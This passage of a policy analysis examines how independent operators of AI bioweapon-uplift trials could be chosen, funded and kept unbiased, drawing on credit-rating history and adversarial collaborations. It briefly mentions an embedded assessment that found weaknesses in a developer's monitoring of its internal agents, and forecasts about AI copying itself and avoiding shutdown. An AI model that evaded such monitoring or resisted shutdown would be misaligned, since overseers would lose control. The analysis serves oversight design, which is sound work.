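The main funders of the Active Site trial were the Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum represents AI developers, so its members had an interest in how their models performed. Hong and colleagues report that the team consulted funders on some aspects of the design, but that the funders had no authority over the design or how the team carried it out.

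The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the trial's ten-member advisory board. The board advised on the design, considered the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two members could not outvote the other eight, but if the board decided by consensus, each member may have had a veto. Whether sponsors could block publication hardly matters in this case, because the result appeared in full and was the kind that developers would want to publish, but it would matter much more if a trial found 20 points of uplift.

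Developers were involved in other ways too. Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with the study's design and operations. Some of this help is hard to avoid, because only the developers can switch off their models' safety classifiers, and they know a great deal about how people use the models.

Random assignment and blinding helped protect the trial's results from this influence, as did a separate, blinded committee of three that decided who had attended enough sessions to count as completing the trial. These steps make it difficult for a funder to alter the outcome once a trial has started, but they offer much less protection against advice given beforehand, such as a suggestion that four hours of user training would be enough. There is no sign that any developer gave biased advice, but under a binding rule the operator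 should publish each company's recommendations and identify the ones the operator accepted.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, outside evaluators began to work inside AI developers' offices with some of the access that employees have. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe the first two of these embedded assessments:

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
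|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One member of METR's staff | METR and Redwood Research |
| Length | Three weeks | Six days on site |
| Subject | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents | How OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face breach |
| Main limit | Covered only part of the monitoring | No chance to question the model involved, and no direct access to infrastructure data |

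The evaluators at Anthropic found several weaknesses that the company had not known about, so even a small assessment can produce unwelcome findings. The evaluators at OpenAI had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In both cases the developer controlled how much the evaluators could see.

Neither assessment measured uplift. In an uplift trial, an embedded evaluator would be most useful for checking model access. They could confirm from inside the developer that participants were using the registered version and that nobody had restored refusals halfway through. Without one, an operator working from its own laboratory would have to rely on the developer's word or on test questions.

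Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of embedding. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, they argue that evaluation on a company's own terms may come to serve the developer rather than the public. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and the paper reports that tensions had already arisen over publishing the findings.

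Charnock and colleagues propose giving the evaluator editorial control. The developer would see each report before publication but could remove only information that meets a narrow definition of "sensitive" agreed beforehand. The evaluator would then tell readers whether the removed material affected the conclusions. This would work well for a trade secret but less well for a biological trial, where the details readers need to judge the task may also be the most dangerous to publish. The operator could send an uncut copy to the authority, so that a dispute over public release would not delay the decision about training.

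The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has written minimum conditions for independent work in a standard called AEF-1. According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results, and have enough access, computing power and time. Dave and colleagues note that the conditions also cover pay that depends on the outcome and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. An operator could meet all these conditions and still hope that the developer will hire it again.

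### What the new verification laws leave to developers

American legislators have started to regulate these evaluators, often under the name "independent verification organisations". Kalkar and colleagues summarise the main measures:

| Measure | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Lets a state agency designate evaluators that show expertise, independence and documented methods | Developers need not use one |
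| Illinois, SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028 | The developer hires the auditor |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Sets up a pilot in which the state selects up to five evaluators | It is only a pilot |
| FRONTIER AI Act, a federal proposal | Would require an assessment every six months by a licensed evaluator | Congress has yet to pass it |

SB 813 could give an authority the list of qualified operators it would need for a lottery. But if developers can choose freely from the list, or ignore it, the list alone won't stop them from choosing the operator likely to find the least uplift. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with California by 2029.

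The Illinois law requires developers to "annually retain a third party" for an audit, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, but leaves the choice of auditor to the developer. Gujarat's old system similarly required an audit by a private firm that the audited company chose. The Illinois audit also checks compliance with the law's own requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, so it would not necessarily include an uplift trial.

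Illinois audits need not be as bad as Gujarat's. A well-known auditor may have more to lose from a scandal, and reporters watch frontier developers more closely than factories. But reputation is weaker protection when outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, and few outsiders could repeat a trial that uses a private model and a secret task.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

A government could also set up an operator itself. In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies provide the full amount, two-thirds of the announced support will come from developers whose models an uplift trial might test.

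*Great Britain*, in the St Kitts Nevis Observer, reports that OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and that Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, whose details the government has yet to announce.

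The lab's first task is to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The description mentions no uplift trials and gives the lab no power over training. Hindustan Times lists a second objective, making sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but this goes further than the work described in the plans. Nobody has appointed the lab to referee uplift trials, so it would be wrong to criticise it as a compromised referee.

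If the government later asked the lab to run uplift trials, the form of the companies' support would matter. The lab can't spend credits elsewhere as it could cash. Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, but a company's credits as only partly so, because the provider may be able to withdraw them. A lab that used Anthropic's models every day to look for vaccines would have a lot to lose from a dispute with Anthropic, even if the trial itself had separate funding.

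Britain's AI Security Institute might be a better candidate, since it already tests frontier models. The government will give it an extra £120 million, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes Britain as trying to act as an "honest broker" on AI. With public funding, the institute wouldn't need developers' money, but it would still depend on a government that worries about losing access to American models.

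### How repeat business can capture an operator

An operator may start out neutral and learn which results its clients like. Suppose it earns a surplus of $300,000 on each trial, and a developer hires it again 90 per cent of the time after a low result but 50 per cent of the time after a high one. If all its later results are low, the operator can expect nine more contracts if its current result is low and five if it is high. A high result therefore costs it four expected contracts, or about $1.2 million in surplus. This penalty isn't written into any contract, so a ban on pay that depends on the outcome would not remove it.

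Choosing the operator by lottery and paying a fixed fee would reduce the penalty to zero, as long as the developer could not get the operator removed from the list. A long contract also helps for a while. Anthropic's five-year agreement with Accenture, for instance, might put little pressure on the evaluators in its second year and much more in its last.

Evaluators may give more favorable ratings when the party they rate pays them, as the history of credit-rating agencies suggests. Until about 1970, investors paid the agencies to judge how likely a bond's issuer was to repay. Moody's then began charging issuers, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's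 began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

The best-known failure came with mortgage securities. Of those that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006, 83 per cent were later downgraded, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Poor models and a collapse in house prices caused some of the downgrades, so the figure does not measure the effect of who paid for the ratings. The bond comparison is better evidence, although it covers only one change in one industry.

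More competition among operators does not necessarily reduce bias. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, the other two gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. An issuer with more agencies to choose from can more easily find a generous one. Having more operators would improve a lottery that assigned them to trials, but it might make the bias worse if developers chose their own.

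In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. Congress reduced the plan to a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the assignment system. An industry is likely to resist losing the power to choose its own evaluators.

Nobody has measured this kind of capture in AI testing. Dave and colleagues mention evaluator independence as a question for simulations like theirs, but their case study examines only the effect of keeping test questions secret. Their simulated market also has only one evaluator, so developers can't hire a different one.

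Jobs can have the same effect as contracts, because an operator's staff may hope to work for a developer later. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, the on-screen study's first author, joined OpenAI in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times. His study had reported large uplift, so the move hardly suggests that he softened the result. Such moves are normal in a small field, and banning them would make good staff even harder to find. A waiting period of about a year before staff could join a developer whose models they had tested would be easier to defend.

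### Operators that gain from an alarming result

Operators can also have reasons to find too much uplift. An organisation founded to reduce biological risk will tend to recruit people who already worry about it, and their opinions may affect the trial's design, much as psychotherapists' allegiances seem to affect the design of their trials. Its donors may also be more willing to pay for another trial if the results of the last one were frightening.

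A halt rule could add a more direct incentive. Under the sample registration, a high result stops training until a later trial clears the model, so another trial is needed immediately. A contract for a second trial of the same size would be worth about $9 million. A low result creates no work until the next training run. The authority could remove this incentive by giving the repeat trial to a different operator.

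The risk of blame also gives an operator a reason to favor stopping a model. If the operator clears a model that somebody later uses in an attack, everyone will know who made the mistake. A mistaken decision to stop a harmless model may never come to light, because nobody will see what the model would have done.

Active Site published its null result, which is some evidence against this worry. But one openly reported trial does not show what other operators would do, especially if their next contract depended on the result.

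An authority would need many trials to identify a biased operator from its record. Suppose one operator's methods add 5 points to the measured uplift, and results otherwise vary between trials with a standard deviation of 10 points. The authority would need about 63 trials from that operator and 63 from another to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. At two trials a year, each operator would need more than 30 years to run them.

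### Why it is hard to replace an operator

The threat of losing the work, which would normally discourage an operator from cutting corners, is weak when hardly anyone else can run the trials. METR says the main barrier to more uplift trials is a shortage of talented people, especially those who can run the operations, rather than cost. The Active Site trial needed four people for over a year, though METR expects later trials to be quicker.

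Suppose three developers each need a trial every six months, and each trial occupies a team for a year. Six teams would be busy all the time, so a lottery could choose between teams only if there were more than six. With only two teams, a developer could build a friendly relationship with both.

The shortage also protects an honest operator. A developer that disliked its last result might have nobody else to hire, so the 50 per cent chance of losing the next contract in the earlier example is less realistic. If training must wait for a valid trial while the authority looks for a replacement, the developer has good reason to keep the existing operator and cooperate. But if training can continue during the search, the developer could complain about the operator and gain a year of training.

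One large trial could reduce the number of teams needed. METR says that most of the cost is fixed and that adding another model is straightforward. Testing four developers' models separately, with 100 people in each arm, takes 800 participants. A single trial with four AI arms and one shared control arm takes 500, which would save about $3.7 million at Active Site's cost per participant. Each AI arm would have to use only one developer's models, whereas Active Site's participants could switch between three developers' models. A shared trial also makes the choice of operator more important, because the results for all four developers could be distorted if an AI arm is badly trained or control participants gain access to AI.

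The authority could also pay a second team to follow each trial closely enough to take over if the first team failed. Four extra salaries would be small compared with the cost of a $500 million halt. But the second team would need the same scarce skills, and its members couldn't run another trial during their year on standby.

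## Can opposing sides design the trial together?

Even if a neutral operator runs the trial, someone has to design it. Rivals will distrust the user training in a developer's design, and the developer will suspect that a rival's design gives the AI arm too much help. In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect opposite results design one study together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. This makes it harder for either side to reject the result over a choice it had accepted.

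### How the procedure works

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out a procedure for such studies. They presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already done something similar. Adapted to an uplift trial, the steps are:

1. Each side writes down how much uplift it expects.
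2. The two sides agree on a trial for which their predictions differ.
3. Each side states which results would change its mind, at least partly, and how it would explain a result it did not expect. An arbiter keeps the record.
4. The arbiter settles disagreements about the design and controls the data.
5. Everyone works to deadlines agreed in advance.
6. The two sides publish together. If one refuses, the arbiter may publish with the other alone.

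The third step is probably the most uncomfortable for a developer. A developer that expects 5 points of uplift might concede that 20 points would show a real danger. If it says no result could change its mind, the authority learns that before paying for the trial.

### What three collaborations settled

Mellers and her colleagues wrote their procedure after using an earlier version themselves. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had given people a description of Linda, a bright, outspoken woman with a history of political activism. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" had misled some of them, since "friends and colleagues" can include people who are only one or the other. He proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are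 active in the feminist movement". Kahneman predicted that people would still make the mistake.

Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description:

| Experiment | Proposed by | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and are" feminists | Whose prediction held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With one other occupation to estimate | Both | 24.6 | 40.2 | Kahneman's |
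| With nothing else to estimate | Hertwig | 21.4 | 21.8 | Hertwig's |
| With five other categories to rank and estimate | Kahneman | 14.3 | 22.8 | Kahneman's |

Hertwig and Kahneman each got the result he had predicted in his follow-up experiment. The outcome depended on whether the students had other categories to estimate, which had seemed a minor detail. Mellers and colleagues agreed that adding categories made people compare them, but Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about the mental process involved. In the first experiment, a similar story about a man called James produced no mistake.

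Twenty years later, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the test with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). Participants again made the mistake with Linda but not with James, and the team found no support for Hertwig's explanation. The original collaboration had therefore shown which detail mattered but had not settled the argument.

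The Cogitate consortium ran a far larger study, which tested two theories of consciousness on 256 people (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network affect one another, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance what would count as a pass or a failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

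Participants looked at faces, objects and letters while the teams recorded their brain activity in three ways. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain both when an image appeared and when it disappeared. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes there recorded that pattern. Integrated information theory predicted that certain areas at the back would stay synchronised as long as the image was visible, but they did not. Both theories also made some correct predictions, and the consortium declined to name a winner.

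It also conceded that the second failure might be due to poor coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in the relevant visual areas. The theory's supporters made the same point and concluded that the results supported their general claim. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that supporters of workspace theory also published their own reading of the data.

Researchers outside the project criticized it more harshly. The New York Times (2025) reported that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and doubted that the project tested the theories "in a meaningful way". He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. According to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, the letter was partly motivated by irritation at press coverage of the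 study, which had presented the theory as a leading one. The theory's supporters replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". The critics had not changed their minds when the study was published in April 2025.

An agreement between a developer and one rival would likewise offer little protection against objections from other rivals. An authority could publish the draft design, hear objections from everyone for a fixed period and then refuse to reopen it. It would also have to work much faster than the consortium, which held its first planning meeting in March 2018, according to ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The pandemic caused some of the delay, but any training run would have finished well within the seven years the consortium took.

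Intrepid, another collaboration on consciousness, has tried to make its results easier to combine. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* commits the project to comparing the theories across all its experiments with a statistical scheme chosen in advance. But *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from the same project, warns that looking for a test about which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises on side issues. A developer and a rival might likewise agree on a task because neither objects to it, even though it has little to do with making a weapon.

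The third case concerned AI itself. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause a catastrophe and 11 who were sceptical. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, describe eight weeks of reading, forecasting and discussion. The question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100:

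| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 31 hours |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 hours |

Even the small movement in the concerned group did not come mainly from the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six members who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

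They also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. People on both sides thought such a test was relevant, but on average, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5, a reduction of about a twentieth. An uplift trial is unlikely to narrow the disagreement much more, so a halt rule should not depend on the trial persuading anyone.

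*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 29 researchers who had taken part in 13 other collaborations. About a third reported that beliefs had shifted, but none said the results had favoured their opponent, and the survey team knew of no collaboration in which one side had openly admitted a thorough defeat. Most participants still thought the work was better than their other research. All 29 came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so the survey probably missed the worst quarrels.

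### Who stalls when the loser must stop training

An academic who dislikes the proposed test can walk away, and Isch and colleagues suspect that people with weak theories avoid these projects altogether. Under a halt rule, someone has to decide what happens to training if the two sides never agree on a design.

Suppose that training continues until the two sides agree. A fair trial in the earlier example has a 69 per cent chance of causing a halt that would cost the developer $500 million, so agreeing to the trial costs it $345 million on average. Another month of argument about the task costs it almost nothing. The developer can delay by asking for one more pilot or objecting to each proposed operator, and every objection may sound reasonable.

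If training stops until the two sides agree on a trial, the developer will accept almost any trial, because even a 31 per cent chance of continuing is better than none. The rival already has the halt it wants, so it becomes the side asking for more pilots. Whichever of these defaults the authority chooses, one side will prefer keeping it to running any trial that could change it.

The way out is for deadlock to lead to a trial instead of a verdict:

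| If the sides do not agree by the deadline | Who gains from stalling |
|---|---|
| Training continues | The developer |
| Training stops | The rival |
| The arbiter writes the protocol | A side that expects the arbiter to share its views |
| The arbiter must choose one side's complete protocol | A side that has filed the more reasonable protocol |

The authority might give the two sides 30 days to design the trial together. If they failed, each would file a complete protocol, and the arbiter would choose one within two weeks. A side that filed nothing would have to accept the other's protocol, much as a defendant who ignores a lawsuit can lose by default.

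Either side could still obstruct the trial after that. The developer might delay access to the model, perhaps citing security, so training should stop if the developer doesn't supply it by a fixed date. If the rival stopped cooperating, the operator should continue the trial without it.

None of this settles whether training should continue during the trial. The developer gains from a slow trial if training continues, but stopping it would delay even a harmless model by months. The authority could reduce the problem by having the sides agree on the design before the training run begins, or by letting the run continue only up to a set amount of compute.

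### Dividing the work between the two sides

A developer that fears a halt has little reason to train the AI arm well, so the authority could give each side the job that it wants to do well:

| Job | Who does it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and user training for the AI arm | The side that expects high uplift | The other side, which looks for help beyond the agreed limits |
| Search training, documents and advice that need no AI | The side that expects low uplift | The other side, which looks for hidden AI use and unrealistic help |
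| Supplying the model without refusals | The developer | The operator, with filed test questions |
| Choosing the task and pass mark | Both sides, or the arbiter | The operator, in a registered pilot |
| Recruiting participants and recording results | The operator | Observers from both sides |

Each side now has a reason to overdo its job rather than neglect it. Too much help is easier to catch than neglect, because a coach who gives away answers will usually leave evidence in transcripts or training materials. The limits on elicitation described earlier define how much help is too much.

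For example, suppose a rival working alone would run a trial in which 48 per cent of people succeed with AI and 18 per cent without it, an uplift of 30 points. The developer adds a good written guide and a course on searching the scientific literature. Both arms receive them, but only the control arm improves, to 24 per cent. The developer's observers then discover that one coach has been explaining part of the task. Without that coaching, 42 per cent of the AI arm would succeed, which reduces the uplift to 18 points. The developer has removed 12 points by improving the comparison and catching a real fault, and it had no opportunity to train the AI arm badly.

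Both sides still need limits on what they can do. Without them, the trial will compare expertly coached AI users with people who have an excellent private library, and both groups may be unlike the target user.

### When one protocol finds 8 points and the other finds 30

Sometimes each side insists on its own complete protocol. Suppose the developer's trial would show 8 points of uplift and the rival's 30. Under the 15-point rule, an authority that ran both trials and averaged the results would get 19 points and stop training. It would also stop training if it used the higher result.

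The authority could instead make the arbiter choose one complete protocol before anyone collects data. Major League Baseball settles some pay disputes this way. The player and the club each name a salary, and the arbitrators choose one. An arbiter cannot know what result either protocol will produce, but can judge how well each one represents the target user. Suppose a fair protocol would produce a result of 18 points. The developer's result would be 10 points away from that and the rival's 12, so an arbiter who judged the protocols well would choose the developer's, and training would continue.

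That decision is wrong, because a fair trial would probably have stopped the run. But the rival lost because it exaggerated more, and it would have won easily with a protocol that found 20 points.

The next table shows how the rival's chances change as its protocol becomes more extreme, while the developer's protocol stays at 8 points. Each trial has 100 people per arm, and 18 per cent succeed without AI. The arbiter chooses the protocol closer to the one it considers fair, which both sides expect to be about 18 points, with a standard deviation of 4.

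| Uplift the rival's protocol would find | Chance of a halt, averaging both trials | Chance of a halt, taking the higher result | Chance of a halt, arbiter chooses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 41% | 81% | 68% |
| 24 points | 59% | 93% | 68% |
| 30 points | 82% | 99% | 47% |

Averaging gives each side the strongest incentive to exaggerate. The rival doubles the chance of a halt by moving from 20 points to 30, and the developer can reduce it by going lower. If the rival's protocol stays at 30 and the developer's falls from 8 points to 4, the chance drops from 82 per cent to 68. But the developer has less room to exaggerate. To bring the average below 15, it would need a protocol in which AI made people perform worse, whereas the rival could still go well above 30.

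Taking the higher result leaves the developer almost nothing to gain from a weak protocol, which is an advantage when the main worry is a missed danger. But it rewards the rival for exaggerating, and it causes more false alarms even if both sides are honest. If two fair trials each had a 19 per cent chance of reaching 15 points by luck, at least one would do so 34 per cent of the time.

When the arbiter must choose, exaggeration can backfire on either side. If the rival goes from 20 points to 30, the chance of a halt falls from 68 per cent to 47. If the developer then goes from 8 points to 4, the chance rises to 60 per cent, because the arbiter becomes more likely to prefer the rival's protocol. This method also needs only one trial instead of two. That trial would cost about $2.5 million at Active Site's cost per participant.

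It works only if both sides can predict the arbiter's judgement fairly well. If the standard deviation of that judgement were 12 points instead of 4, going from 20 points to 30 would lower the rival's chance only from 54 per cent to 52. The authority should therefore describe the target user in detail and publish the arbiter's reasons in past cases. It should also forbid the arbiter from combining parts of the two protocols. Otherwise, each side would again make extreme demands on every item in the hope of meeting halfway.

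### Why two advocates can reveal more than one investigator

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) examines when a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who each want a particular decision and can hide evidence but not falsify it. Even a decision-maker who believes whatever it sees will decide correctly if, for every wrong decision, some party prefers the right one and has the evidence to prove it. The developer in an earlier example ran five trials and reported only the lowest result. A rival with access to all five would reveal the other four results if they supported a halt.

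*Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, explains why someone might pay two partisans instead of one impartial investigator. If an investigator's pay depends on the decision, one who has found strong evidence for one side has little reason to look for evidence for the other, because finding both may leave the decision where it would have been with no evidence. The operator of an uplift trial has a similar problem. If it works hard on both arms and raises success by 10 points in each, the uplift is the same as if it had done nothing. Giving each arm its own advocate gives both advocates a reason to keep working.

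*Competition in Persuasion* (2017), by Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, extends the earlier model of a prosecutor who chooses the investigation. In the example with 70 dangerous models and 30 safe ones, a developer that designed the only trial could reduce the number of halts to 40, and a rival could raise it to 100. If both can add any test they like, the side that dislikes the current decision about a model gains by adding a test as long as some doubt remains, because new evidence might reverse the decision and cannot make it worse for that side. They stop only when it is clear which models are dangerous, and those 70 are halted.

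Experimental evidence for these ideas comes mostly from settings where much less is at stake than a halted training run. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) compared two AI advisers arguing opposite sides with a single adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. Debate helped people assess claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

### When competition between advocates fails

Gentzkow and Kamenica's result requires each side to be able to add whatever evidence it wants, regardless of what the other does. A rival without access to the model cannot do this, so the developer is again the only designer, and halts in the example fall from 70 back to 40. But few developers would give a competitor an unreleased model that does not refuse requests, and no government would want a hostile state to have it. The rival could instead nominate specialists, who could work at a secure site under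 the operator's supervision once the authority had vetted them.

Unequal skill can do as much damage. Suppose a fair trial would find success rates of 36 per cent with AI and 18 per cent without it. The rival's engineers do not know the model well, so their AI arm reaches only 31 per cent. The developer's experts do excellent work on the control arm and raise its rate to 23 per cent. The uplift falls from 18 points to 8, and the chance of a halt drops from 69 per cent to about 13, although both sides tried their best. The developer should therefore have to share its prompts, tools and internal advice on using the model, and answer the other side's questions.

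The developer also tends to have more money behind its side, because it would bear the whole cost of a halt, while the benefit might be spread over several rivals, each of which would rather another paid to argue for one. A common fund could give both sides the same budget, but that would not make up for the developer's years of experience with the model.

Competition also fails if the two sides want the same result. When a halt would bind everyone, a developer and its closest competitor may both prefer to keep training, in which case neither will work hard to find uplift. The authority would then have to hire a team, such as biosecurity specialists, to argue for a high result, and pay it a bonus for any uplift that the developer checks and can't refute. That team would have a strong incentive to exaggerate, so the developer would need enough access to its work to detect exaggeration.
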